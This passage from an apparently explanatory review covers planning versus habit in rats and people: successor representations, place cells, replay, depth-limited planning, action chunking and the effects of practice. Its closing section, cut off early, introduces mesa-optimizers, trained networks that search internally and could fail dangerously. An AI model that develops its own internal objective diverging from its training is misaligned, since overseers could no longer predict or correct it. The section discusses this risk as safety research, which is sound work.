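They also had the algorithms generate their own routes and compared these with the real ones. The SR learner's routes were the closest overall. However, the planner's routes were closer than the SR learner's in people's first five trials on a new layout (p = 0.004), while the SR learner's were closer in the last five (p < 0.001).

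Practice may have moved people from planning to stored predictions, but the later trials on each layout also started from points with longer and more complicated routes to the goal. People may therefore have relied less on planning because the problem was harder, rather than because they knew the layout better.

The comparison supports the SR over model-free learning more clearly than over planning. The planner in the simulations searched for the best route and reached the goal more often than the rats did, so a planner that looked only a few steps ahead might have matched the rats better. The SR learner was also no better than the planner at predicting which layouts the rats would find hard (p = 0.35). An SR describes the rats' routes fairly well, but the results don't show that rats store one.

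### Place cells and grid cells as a predictive map

The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. The traditional view is that they encode the animal's current location. Carvalho and colleagues describe a 2017 proposal by Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman that place cells instead encode where the animal expects to go.

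On this theory, each place cell corresponds to a column of M. In the six-state example, the cell for state 5 should fire most in state 5, slightly less in states 3 and 1, and not at all in states 2, 4 and 6. The activity of all the cells at one moment corresponds to a row of M, which lists where the animal is likely to go from its current position.

Several features of place cells fit this idea. Their fields tend to stretch along walls instead of crossing them, as an animal's path does. When rats repeatedly run along a track in one direction, the fields grow backwards, towards where the rats come from. M changes in the same way, because earlier positions come to predict later ones. Place cells also fire differently when rats switch from foraging to running directly to a goal. M would change too, because it depends on the animal's policy.

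The theory also covers grid cells, which are found in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex and fire at many points that form a regular hexagonal pattern. Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed that they encode the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers across the states that keeps its shape when multiplied by a matrix, and changes only in size. If the matrix of single-step transitions T multiplies a pattern e by a number μ, then

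T e = μ e and M e = e / (1 − γμ)

For γ = 0.9, M multiplies a broad, smooth pattern with μ close to 1 by almost ten and leaves a pattern with μ equal to 0 unchanged, so it emphasises patterns that vary gradually across the environment. Like the firing of grid cells, these patterns repeat at regular distances in an open space and become distorted in a trapezoid-shaped box. They aren't usually hexagonal, but they come closer to being hexagonal if firing rates in the model can't be negative.

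The resemblance to grid cells is weak evidence for the SR because M and T have the same eigenvectors. Grid cells could therefore help the brain store single steps just as well as long-run predictions. The evidence from place cells is more specific, but researchers knew about the backward growth and the effect of changing the rats' task long before 2017. Other theories also explain some of these findings. For example, if place cells respond to nearby boundaries, a wall would shape their fields whether or not the animal expected to cross it.

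Some human brain scans also fit the theory. Carvalho and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Garvert and others, in which people saw objects in an order that seemed random but followed a hidden network of links. Activity in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex reflected which objects tended to follow which. In *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events* (2023), Ekman, Kusch and colleagues showed people a fixed sequence of four items and found activity resembling an SR in the visual cortex and hippocampus. These studies suggest that the brain predicts several steps ahead even outside navigation, but they don't show that people use those predictions to choose between actions.

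### Place cells that ignore locked doors

If place cells encode M, their firing should change when the animal can no longer get from one place to another. Experimenters have seen changes near new barriers, but a barrier also alters what the animal sees and how it moves. Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*, avoided this problem by locking doors. Their maze had four identical boxes arranged in a square and joined by swing doors. A locked door looked and felt the same as an unlocked one until a rat tried to push it open.

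Five rats moved between the boxes to find food while the researchers recorded from the CA1 region of the hippocampus. In some sessions the researchers locked one door completely, and in others they made all four doors open in only one direction. The rats learned quickly, pushing locked doors less often than open ones even in the first quarter of a session.

The rats' place cells showed no matching change. The researchers recorded 261 place cells in the experiments with one locked door and 161 in those with one-way doors. They compared firing only while the rats were foraging, to rule out effects of the rats' changed routes. Firing maps from before and after the doors were locked differed no more than maps from two sessions with every door open. Of 56 cells with a field near a fully locked door, only three changed in a way that the lock might explain. Most fields near a door didn't extend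 through it even when it was open.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the theory, because the rats' behaviour showed that they knew which doors were locked. Duvelle and colleagues suggest that place cells might look more like an SR when animals repeat the same routes, which makes their future positions easier to predict. Connections might also be stored in a different part of the hippocampal system, or in the order in which place cells fire rather than the location of their fields.

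### Replay that follows new barriers

When a rat pauses, its place cells sometimes fire in a rapid sequence that traces a path through the environment. This is called replay. *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers* (Widloski and Foster, 2022) examined whether these paths change when the layout does. Rats searched for chocolate milk in a square arena with nine wells. Before each session, the researchers usually put see-through barriers into six of twelve slots, giving 924 possible arrangements. The same well held the reward on every second trial of a session, and this well changed between sessions.

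The researchers compared how well the replayed paths fitted the current arrangement of barriers with how well they fitted the other 923 arrangements. In 27 of 31 sessions with barriers, the paths fitted the real arrangement better than they fitted at least 95% of the others. The replayed paths adapted quickly within a session, even in rats that had experienced dozens of conflicting layouts. Rats were also more likely to visit the rewarded well after a replay that ended there.

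Most place fields stayed where they were. When Widloski and Foster compared individual cells across neighbouring sessions, 58% of the comparisons met their criterion for stability. Firing was least stable near barriers that had moved, and it tended to return to its earlier pattern when a barrier returned to its old position. Some cells therefore responded to the layout, although the researchers think these cells were probably coding local features such as the barriers.

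*Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* complicates this contrast between stable fields and flexible replay. In recordings from a four-room maze whose doors locked partway through the experiment, new place fields appeared after replay at a recently locked door. Locking a door may therefore affect a few cells even when most fields stay the same, and replay may help produce the change.

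These findings seem to fit a brain that stores single links between states and joins them into paths at least as well as they fit a brain that stores the successor matrix M. If replay drew its paths from an ordinary SR, those paths should have kept crossing new barriers until the rat had relearned the affected predictions.

However, replay around barriers doesn't rule out every kind of stored long-run table. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* describes simulated replays based on Piray and Daw's default representation, which an agent can correct efficiently when a few links change. These replays avoided the barriers in three successive environments, but the researchers gave the model the positions of the new barriers, while the rats had to discover them.

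## Shallow search, chunked actions and offline planning

The successor representation (SR) reduces the computation needed at the moment of choice by storing predictions of future states. An agent can also reduce this computation by planning only a few steps ahead, choosing a whole sequence of actions at once, or planning while idle. All of these methods combine stored results with planning, so an agent might be able to shift gradually between relying on stored results and planning.

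### Planning a few steps ahead

An agent can look k steps ahead and use a stored value for everything after that. If it knows for certain where each action leads, its estimate for action a in state s is

Qₖ(s, a) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ max Q_stored(sₖ, a′)

The terms r₀ to rₖ₋₁ are the rewards the agent foresees, and sₖ is the state it expects to reach after k steps. If it isn't certain, it averages over the states that might follow. At a depth of zero, the agent uses only the stored value, so it acts from habit in the model-free sense. If k covers the whole route, it plans fully. Okitsu and Sakai's agent worked in much the same way with a fixed depth, but Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues propose that people adjust the depth to the time and memory they have (*Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, 2016).

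Suppose a rat can take a left, middle or right path, each of which passes through a junction to a box of food. The boxes have long been worth 8, 6 and 4, and the rat's stored values at the start and at the junctions match. The experimenter then reduces the left box to 2 and lets the rat walk there from the left junction until the stored value at that junction is also 2. The right box goes up to 10, which the rat discovers by being placed inside it. With no discounting, the rat's next choice at the start depends on how far it looks ahead:

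| Steps planned | Left | Middle | Right | Choice | Food it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 4 | Left | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | Middle | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 | Right | 10 |

Each extra step of planning helps here because the rat's knowledge is more up to date closer to the food, but extra steps don't always help. If the left box then rose to 12 and the rat learned this only by being placed in it, a rat with no planning would choose left and be right by luck, while a rat planning one step would choose the middle.

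To find out how deeply people plan, Keramati and colleagues gave 30 students a task with two choices per trial. The first choice led to one of two intermediate states, and the second led to one of four final states, only one of which contained a point. The point stayed in the same place for about five trials and then moved. Each choice had its usual result 70% of the time. A rare result on the second choice led to a final state that was easier to reach from the other intermediate state. After winning a point, people should therefore repeat or switch their first choice depending on how far ahead they plan:

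| Results of the two choices | No planning | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, usual | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual, rare | Repeat | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare, usual | Repeat | Switch | Switch |
| Rare, rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Half of the students had two seconds for each response and the other half had 0.7 seconds. Both groups showed signs of two-step planning, but the signs were stronger in the group with more time, both after trials with a point (p = 0.011) and after those without one (p = 0.027). The one-step pattern was stronger under time pressure after trials with a point (p = 0.034), but not after trials without one (p = 0.9). The best-fitting models for both groups mixed one-step and two-step planning and included no purely habitual first choices. In these models, one-step planning had more weight under time pressure (p < 0.01).

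The students can't simply have stopped thinking after one step. The first step never earned a point, so without stored values for the intermediate states, both options would have looked equally good. This is fairly good evidence that people combine the two kinds of knowledge within a single decision, although each group had only 15 students. As in the two-step task, the stored values may also have little in common with the habits of an overtrained rat.

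### Choosing a sequence and running it unchecked

Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, give the example of someone who decides to eat at a restaurant across the road. The decision depends on a goal, but heading for the crossing, looking left and walking across follow as one practised sequence. Deliberation resumes when the person reads the menu. On this view, the goal-directed system compares single actions and whole sequences by the reward each tends to bring. If it picks a sequence, the actions run to the end in a fixed order, whatever state each leads to.

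Chunking actions can make a goal-directed animal look habitual. Suppose a rat has joined pressing the lever, collecting the pellet and returning to the lever into one chunk. It knows roughly how good the whole chunk is, but no longer works this out from the separate steps. Devaluing the pellet lowers the value of a step in the middle, but the rat's estimate for the whole chunk stays the same, so it keeps choosing it.

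A year earlier, Dezfouli and Balleine, in *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning*, had proposed a rule for when chunks form. If an agent always follows action a with action a′, it saves the time τ that it would have spent on the second decision. But it loses reward whenever a′ isn't the best action in the state it reaches. It should join the two actions if

Σ P(s′ | s, a) [max Q(s′, b) − Q(s′, a′)] < R̄ τ

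where R̄ is again the average reward per second. The left side multiplies the probability of each next state by what the agent would lose there by not taking the best action b.

For example, pressing a lever might turn on a light half the time and sound a tone the other half. Going to the food cup is the best response to the light, but after the tone it earns only one drop of juice, while another action would earn two. Always going to the cup therefore loses half a drop per press on average. If the rat earns 0.2 drops a second, joining the actions is worthwhile only if it saves more than 2.5 seconds per press.

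The agent can estimate this loss from its reward prediction errors, without working through every combination of actions. Once a chunk has formed, the agent stops calculating errors inside it, so a bad chunk could last a long time. Dezfouli and Balleine infer that an agent should wait until it is confident before forming a chunk, which would explain why habits need practice. A chunk can then grow one action at a time. *Chunking as the result of an efficiency computation trade-off* also predicts longer chunks with practice. Its explanation is that repetition reduces the computation long movements require.

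Chunks can also help an agent plan further ahead. With two options at each step, an agent looking nine actions ahead has 512 sequences to compare. If it instead chooses between two three-action chunks at each step, it can look equally far ahead by comparing only eight sequences, though it will miss any better sequence that its chunks don't allow.

Dezfouli and Balleine support their theory with a test of 32 rats that had earned sugar solution 120 or 360 times by pressing a lever. Letting the rats fill up on the solution reduced pressing only in those with less training. The researchers then retrained all the rats and gave them an omission test, in which each press delayed the solution by ten seconds. Again, only the less-trained rats pressed less than control rats, which received the solution at the same times whether or not they pressed.

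According to the theory, the overtrained rats failed both the devaluation and omission tests because they were running a sequence of actions without checking its results. Dezfouli and Balleine argue that model-free learning can't easily explain the omission result, since the delayed rewards should have produced large prediction errors. This argument seems weaker than they suggest, because a model-free learner would also fail the omission test if long training makes its stored values slow to change. It would fail the devaluation test in any case.

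In their 2013 experiment, fifteen people pressed one of two keys to reach one of two slot machines, then pressed one of the same keys to play it. On the first press, each key usually led to a particular machine. The chances of winning on each machine changed independently, so a win with the left key on one machine gave no reason to press the left key on the other.

People did so anyway, but mainly when they had won on the previous trial and had just repeated their first key press (p < 0.008). If they had assumed that the machines were alike, they would also have repeated the second key after changing the first. After a win, their second press was also faster when it completed the old sequence (p < 0.001). A comparison of models favoured action sequences over separate decisions at each stage, with 99% confidence. However, neither kind of model predicted that, after a win, people who changed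 their first key and reached the other machine would repeat the second key less than half the time.

Dezfouli and Balleine accept that this doesn't rule out model-free habits elsewhere. A better test would present a familiar stimulus outside its usual sequence. The stimulus should still trigger the response if the habit is a stimulus-response association, but not if the response depends on having started the sequence.

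The mistakes that practised animals make provide some further support. In *Habits as action sequences*, Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014) describe a monkey that kept pressing a learned series of buttons to the end even when its reward arrived partway through. Carr and Watson's rats, which ran into the end wall of a shortened alley, may have made the same kind of mistake. Dezfouli and colleagues also report that habitual behaviour can become goal-directed again during a long extinction test, presumably because the sequences break up into single actions. The 2011 time-cost theory predicted the same recovery for a different reason, so this result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

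### Using the model between choices

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's Dyna method (1990) lets an agent plan before it has to choose. The agent learns stored values and a model of what each action leads to, both from experience. When idle, it recalls a state and an action, uses the model to predict the next state and reward, and updates the stored value as if this had really happened. When it has to act, it looks up the stored values.

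In the earlier lever example, the stored values of pressing and of going to the cup are both 1 when the food becomes worthless. With a learning rate of 0.5, replaying going to the cup lowers its value to 0.5, and then replaying the press lowers the value of pressing to 0.75. After three such pairs of replays, the value of pressing is 0.31. Reaching that value through real experience took four presses and pellets. The order matters because if the rat had replayed the press first, the value of going to the cup would still have been 1, and the value of pressing would not have changed.

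A rat that had already updated its values through offline replay would press less from the start of the extinction test, even though it was only using a stored value by then. The devaluation test therefore can't show whether an animal plans when it chooses or has planned already. But Dyna needs enough time for replay, and *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* notes that it falls back to ordinary model-free learning in truly new situations.

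Gershman, Markman and Otto, in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (2014), looked for this kind of planning in several hundred students. The students first learned that option A led to one screen and option B to another. They then chose between A, which paid two cents, and B, which paid one. Next, they started on the later screens and found that B's screen paid up to 25 cents and A's at most two. Finally, they chose between A and B again without seeing the results.

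Only the first step paid in this last phase, so a planner who understood the rules would still choose A. A model-free learner would also choose A, because it had never reached the 25 cents through B. A Dyna agent would move towards B, because replay would have added the later reward to B's stored value.

Before the change, students chose B on 8 to 17% of trials. The table shows how often they chose it at the end, and how this depended on distraction (counting high-pitched tones), practice and rest.

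| What the researchers varied | Chose B with it | Chose B without it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting tones while learning the later rewards | 41% | 56% |
| 50 trials to learn those rewards instead of 30, while counting | 54% | 33% |
| Three minutes' rest after learning while counting | 54% | 40% |
| Counting tones during the final choices | 46% | 55% |
| The same, with clearer instructions | 48% | 46% |

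The first three differences were statistically reliable and the last two weren't. This suggests that students did the relevant thinking before the final choices, especially as a few minutes of music helped them without giving them new information. Gershman and colleagues don't claim that this proves the students used Dyna. Some students may have misunderstood which rewards counted. During the rest, students could also have consciously worked out that B led to more money and remembered that conclusion, which would be offline planning without gradual changes in stored values.

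### What the brain replays

Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, looked for signs of replay in 24 people in a brain scanner. Participants played thieves who chose a route and then a place to steal from. After learning the best route, they practised only the second choice, with three 30-second rests. In some rounds the amounts they could steal changed, making the other route better. A face marked the first choice and the later pictures were scenes, or the other way round, so the researchers could tell from brain activity which stage people might be replaying.

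When the best route had changed, people who showed more brain activity related to the first choice during the rests were more likely to switch routes later (correlation 0.54, p = 0.007). This relationship was absent when the best route stayed the same. Stronger brain responses to surprising rewards also predicted more replay, consistent with the idea that the brain replays what it most needs to update.

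These correlations fit Dyna well, but they don't show that replay caused the better choices. The method could detect a category of picture but not a particular memory or the order of events, so people may simply have been thinking about the route.

Mattar and Daw (2018) proposed a rule for what an agent should replay. *Exploring replay* explains that each replay in their theory uses the model to update one stored value, and is useful only if the update changes what the agent will do. A replay is worth the gain from behaving better in a state, multiplied by the need, which is how often the agent expects to be in that state and is an entry in the SR. An update that would gain 4 units of reward in a place the rat expects to visit 0.5 times is worth 2, while one that would gain 10 in a place it expects to visit 0.1 times is worth only 1.

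This is better as a standard for useful replay than as a description of what the brain calculates, because calculating the exact gain requires doing much of the update first. Replay may also have other purposes. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found more replay of possible future paths before a choice when planning was more useful. After learning the result, people replayed paths they had visited less often recently, which looks more like preserving memories. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* explains existing findings without assuming that replay serves to improve behaviour.

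### Stored responses that look like planning

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed with simulations that model-free strategies can look model-based in some versions of the two-step task. This can happen, for example, when the learner stores responses to a richer description of its situation.

In the earlier example with pink and blue screens, a planner who has just won on blue chooses option B because it usually leads back to blue. But someone who has played long enough may have learned "after a win on blue, choose B" as a simple rule that tends to be rewarded. There are only four such rules to learn, one for a win and one for a loss on each screen, and none requires knowing where A and B lead.

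Changing the links distinguishes the two strategies. A planner who sees that B now leads to pink adjusts immediately, but someone using the stored rule has to relearn it. The same doubt applies to Keramati's three-stage task, because students might have learned which first choice tends to be rewarded after a win in each of the four final states. The effect of time pressure is some evidence against this, since a stored response should be quick.

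### Small improvements and working models

Depth-limited planning can develop gradually. An agent needs some knowledge of where its actions lead, but a model of just the next step is useful if the stored values of the states it leads to are accurate. The agent can then look further ahead whenever the benefit is worth the extra time.

Chunks can also develop gradually, because even a pair of actions saves time. An agent can run a chunk without a model, but choosing one to reach a goal requires knowing what the whole sequence produces. Dezfouli and Balleine acknowledge that an agent could instead learn and store a value for each sequence, in which case neither the choice nor the actions would involve planning.

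Dyna needs a reasonably accurate model before its simulated experience is useful, because errors in the model become errors in the stored values. An agent could start by replaying exact memories, which would spread known rewards back to earlier actions. But replaying a memory of a good pellet would keep the value of pressing high after the pellet had become disgusting. To lower that value, the agent has to combine the old memory of what pressing produces with the new value of the food.

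An agent can get steadily better at a familiar planning task without using a model or learning to plan, because each detail added to its description of the situation can improve a stored response.

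## How practice, childhood and evolution change planning

A rat that presses a lever for food can make the same response for weeks, so it gains little from planning. Practice might have a different effect on a task where the best action keeps changing, or where every decision is new. In mazes, practice reduces the signs of planning, but they return when the reward moves. In a board game, practice makes people plan further ahead. Children plan more as they grow up, and simulations suggest that some habitats favour the evolution of planning.

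### Rats at a junction

A rat learning a maze sometimes stops at a junction and looks back and forth between the paths before it picks one. Tolman called this vicarious trial and error, because he thought the rat was trying out the paths in its memory. *The hippocampus and exploration* describes the three phases he saw. At first, rats choose at random and don't pause. Then they pause often while their choices improve, and they stop pausing once they rarely make mistakes. Iguchi and colleagues later proposed a similar sequence for lever pressing.

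Johnson and Redish (2007) studied what the hippocampus does during these pauses by using place cell activity to estimate a position from moment to moment. *On the use of cognitive maps* (Johnson, 2008) describes the recordings in detail, which came from 237 cells in three rats. One maze had four T-shaped junctions in a row on the way to food, and the correct turns stayed the same all day. The other had a single junction, and a high or low tone on each lap signalled which side had food.

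When a rat paused at the last junction, its hippocampal activity represented positions ahead of it, first along one arm and then along the other. These sweeps lasted about 0.15 seconds and took up about 9% of the rat's time at the junction. They rarely covered both arms at once, which they would have done if the activity spread forwards from the rat in all directions. They also occurred when a rat had taken a wrong turn and was about to go back.

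In the maze with fixed turns, the sweeps went down both arms on early laps, then mostly down one, and later largely disappeared. In the maze with the tone, where the correct turn changed from lap to lap, the sweeps continued. Redish's 2016 review, *Vicarious Trial and Error*, describes the same pattern for pausing, which fades as rats settle into a fixed route. The evidence from the sweeps is limited, because it comes from four recording sessions and the average number of sweeps per lap ranged from 0.2 to 1.1 without a clear difference between the two mazes.

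It is also uncertain whether a sweep means the rat is deliberating. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019) found activity that alternated constantly between two upcoming paths, eight times a second, in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*. If the hippocampus does this all the time, a single sweep is weak evidence of deliberation. Pausing is probably a better sign, because it depends on how hard the choice is. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* lists studies in which animals paused more when two outcomes were close in value, when they started from different places, or when the evidence conflicted.

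### When the reward moves

Pausing comes back when the task changes. In *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012) repeatedly moved the reward in a maze. Healthy rats paused more while looking for its new location than on trials after they had found it. Rats with a damaged hippocampus chose less accurately and didn't show this difference.

The switch can also happen within a single trial. In *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, Hasz and Redish (2018) built a maze version of the two-step task, with two junctions per trial. Rats paused less at the first junction as they repeated the same choices. At the second junction, repetition made no difference, and rats paused more only when their first choice had led somewhere unexpected. (Before Hasz and Redish corrected it, the abstract mistakenly said that pausing at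 the first junction increased with repetition.) A mixture of model-based and model-free learning explained the rats' choices better than either alone.

Practice in a maze removes the need to deliberate while the correct turn stays the same, but it doesn't seem to remove the ability. Similarly, animals overtrained to press a lever can still know what it produces. In *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016) reproduced the change from deliberation to habit in simulated T-mazes, using a theory in which an agent acts partly to gain information. Such an agent has little reason to deliberate once it has nothing left to find out.

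### Planning further ahead with practice

In board games, a player who has learned one position still has to work out the next. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, describe a long debate about whether expert players mostly recognise patterns or look further ahead. Chess is too complicated to model an individual player's choices well, while the usual laboratory tasks end after two or three steps, which is too few for deep planning.

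van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, chose a game in between. Two players take turns to place pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 12 million billion possible positions.

The researchers estimated how far ahead people planned by fitting a model to their moves. The model gives each position a rough value by counting features, such as three pieces in a row with a free space beside them. It then tries a few promising moves, the opponent's best replies, and so on, dropping branches that look poor. It also leaves out some features at random, just as people overlook them. Planning depth is the length of the sequence of best moves that the model has found for both players when it stops searching.

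In the main experiment, 30 people played against a computer in five sessions. Their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session (p < 0.001), or one move from the first session to the last. They also overlooked fewer features. They played faster, so they weren't planning more deeply just by taking longer. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to score about 63% against their former selves. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. People's sense of which features mattered didn't improve.

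Data from a mobile app gave a similar result. Among 1,000 randomly chosen users who had played at least 100 games, planning depth rose by roughly one move over those games (p < 0.001). These users did get better at judging features, perhaps because they started out worse at it than the laboratory players.

The absolute depth estimates, about four to six moves, are probably too high. The model stops searching at random times and often continues after its decision is settled, whereas people tend to stop sooner. A version with a more realistic stopping rule gave lower depths, but depth still rose with practice. The model also predicted which squares people looked at and how long they took to move, which makes it more likely that people were searching in a similar way.

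Another 30 people played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned more deeply when they had more time (p = 0.019), but they didn't play significantly better (p = 0.21). According to the model, they also overlooked more features when they had longer, which cancelled out the benefit of deeper planning.

Recognising patterns may help players look further ahead. Experienced players were better at rebuilding positions from memory, specifically the features that the model uses to judge a position. Van Opheusden and colleagues think that this lets them evaluate more positions in the same time, and so search further. If so, players did store something through practice, as in a habit, but it was a quicker way to judge positions, and they still had to search for a move.

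Researchers can miss this kind of planning if they use simpler tasks. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex searched less deeply in four-in-a-row, but neither they nor the comparison groups showed any sign of model-based planning on a two-step task.

### Practice when rewards keep changing

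In the two-step task, the chances of reward keep drifting, so no first choice stays the best for long. Earlier work had found that people's choices become less model-based when they do a second task at the same time. *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training* (Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2015) tested whether practice changes this.

A group of 22 people did the two-step task for three days. In half of the blocks each day, they also saw two digits and had to remember which was larger in value and which was larger in print. Another 23 people did the two-step task for three days but saw the digits only on the third. The researchers estimated a weight, w, which is 0 for purely model-free choices and 1 for purely model-based ones.

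On the first day, the digits lowered w by 0.12 in the first group (p = 0.01). They made no reliable difference in the second group, which had already had two days of practice. Over three days, the first group's w rose by 0.32 in the blocks with digits (p < 0.001) and by 0.11 in those without (p = 0.002).

The comparison between the groups is weaker than it looks because it relies on a separate test of each group. The rise within the first group is more direct evidence, but those people had also practised remembering the digits. The final analysis excluded 20 of the 65 participants, most of them because they did poorly on the digits.

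The practised people may have planned more efficiently. Or they may have done the calculation at the end of each trial and stored the result, as a Dyna agent would, or learned a rule that imitates planning. Economides and colleagues couldn't distinguish these possibilities. They suggest that their result differs from the devaluation experiments because an overtrained rat practises one action for one reward, while their participants practised using the structure of a task.

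More practice doesn't necessarily make people plan more or act more out of habit. Grosskurth, Bach and colleagues (2019), in *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control*, gave 20 people 1,005 trials over five weekly sessions, without a distracting task. People became faster at the second choice, but the balance between model-based and model-free control stayed about the same. Practice may therefore protect planning from distraction without increasing it much otherwise.

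### Rats that kept planning

Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2017), in *Dorsal hippocampus contributes to model-based planning*, trained rats for much longer on their own two-step task. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, a later study with the same task, describes the procedure. A rat first pokes its nose into one of two ports. One choice makes the left water port available 80% of the time and the right one 20%, and the other choice reverses these chances. At any moment, one water port gives water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap without warning.

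When an unusual transition led to water, the trained rats tended to switch to the other choice next time, as a planner would. Unlike people's choices, the rats' choices showed little sign of model-free learning. *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* reports that the researchers thought the rats' longer training might explain this difference. Temporarily inactivating the hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, made the rats' choices less model-based.

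This seems to be the opposite of the overtraining effect. But the links between choices and water ports never changed for a given rat, so a rat could have learned a simple rule for each outcome, such as "after water on the right, poke left". Akam, Costa and Dayan warned about this kind of stored response. The inactivation results are some evidence against this explanation, though a rat following such a rule would still need to remember what happened on the last trial. Changing the links after long training would be a better test.

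Practice may have such different effects because looking ahead is worthwhile only when the likely gain justifies the delay, as in the time-cost theory by Keramati and colleagues. Practice in a stable maze reduces the gain almost to nothing, because the rat already knows which way to turn. When rewards keep moving or positions are always new, the gain stays high, and practice may make looking ahead quicker. Difficulty also seems to favor looking ahead, at least up to a point. In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, greater complexity made people more likely to move from model-free to model-based control.

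### From toddlers to adults

Klossek, Russell and Dickinson (2008) studied children aged one to four and found that the older ones were more goal-directed. The children touched pictures on a screen to watch cartoon clips, with a different picture for each clip. The researchers showed them one clip repeatedly until it became boring, then let them touch the pictures without playing any clips. Children older than about two touched the picture for the boring clip less than the other picture, but the youngest touched both about equally. If habits always grew out of goal-directed actions, one might expect the youngest children to be the most goal-directed.

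The youngest children behaved like overtrained rats, even though they had not been trained for long. They may have forgotten which clip each picture played, or they may not yet have been able to combine that knowledge with how much they now wanted the clip.

Planning over two steps seems to appear in adolescence. Decker, Otto and colleagues (2016), in *From Creatures of Habit to Goal-Directed Learners*, gave a two-step task to people aged 8 to 25. All age groups showed model-free learning. Model-based choice was absent in the children, appeared in the adolescents and was stronger in the adults. Even the children slowed down after an unusual transition, so they had apparently learned which screens usually followed which choices but didn't use this knowledge when choosing.

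Children can do better in a task that rewards planning more. Smid, Kool and colleagues (2023), in *Computational and behavioral markers of model-based decision making in childhood*, changed the task so that model-based choices earned larger gains. They found signs of model-based choice in 85 children aged 5 to 11, including the youngest, and more of it in older children. Unlike adults, the children didn't adjust how much they planned according to how much it was worth. The ability to tell when planning is worthwhile may therefore develop later than the ability to plan.

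Planning also has parts that needn't develop together. In *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning*, Ma, Phaneuf and colleagues used the game four-in-a-row to measure three of these parts separately in people aged 8 to 25. None of these studies can separate the effects of brain maturation from those of years of general experience, so they don't show that practice at any one task makes a child plan.

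### Where planning helps an animal survive

Evolution can change whether an animal is able to plan. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators in complex natural environments*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated prey that had to reach safety while a predator hunted them, and varied how far the animals could see and how much cover there was. Some prey relied on habit, repeating routes that had worked before. Others imagined possible moves and the predator's likely responses, then picked the most promising move.

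Planning gave a significant advantage only in conditions like those on land. Animals can see much further through air than through water, so a fish often notices a predator too late to compare several ways to escape. Long sight wasn't enough on its own, because prey in the open had nowhere to hide and prey in dense cover could seldom see the predator. The advantage was greatest in a patchy landscape, like a savanna, where prey could watch the predator from a distance and use clumps of cover to hide.

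This shows where planning would help in one kind of encounter, but it doesn't show why planning evolved. Finding food or dealing with other members of a group might also favour planning, including under water. In related work on living animals, Mugan, Hoffman and Redish (2024) recorded neural activity in rats searching for food in mazes of varying complexity, and found that hippocampal sequences reached further from the rat in more complex mazes.

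Evolution and childhood mostly affect whether an animal can plan, while practice affects whether it plans on a particular task. Adult rats and people can therefore be good at planning and still form habits in situations that stay the same.

| Time span | Direction of change | Condition that seems to decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Laps of a maze within a day | Away from deliberation, and back when the reward moves | Whether the same turn keeps paying |
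| Days or weeks of lever pressing | Often towards habit, sometimes towards goal-directed action first | The schedule, the number of responses and how reliably signals predict food |
| Three days to five weeks on a two-step task, in people | Little change, or planning that better withstands distraction | Whether rewards keep drifting, and whether people have another task to do |
| About 100 board games | Towards deeper planning | New positions in every game, and quicker judgement of each one |
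| Long training on a two-step task, in rats | Model-based choices persist | Rewards that swap without warning, though a stored rule could look the same |
| Childhood and adolescence | Towards goal-directed action, then planning over several steps | Maturation and experience, and how much planning pays |
| Evolution, in simulations | Towards planning in some habitats on land | Seeing far enough ahead, with patchy cover to use |

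## What the animal evidence implies about training pressure on artificial agents

Developers usually train a neural network by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights in many small steps to improve its score on a task. Developers choose the score but not how the network achieves it, so the network may learn a large collection of stored responses, or it may learn to plan. AI safety researchers want to know which of these further training favours, because a network that plans could fail in more dangerous ways. Studies of rats and people offer some guidance, though both differ from networks in several relevant ways.

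### How a planning network could fail

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If it finds a network that is also an optimizer, that network is called a mesa-optimizer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that a mesa-optimizer can arise whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, even one that only learns to predict the next word.

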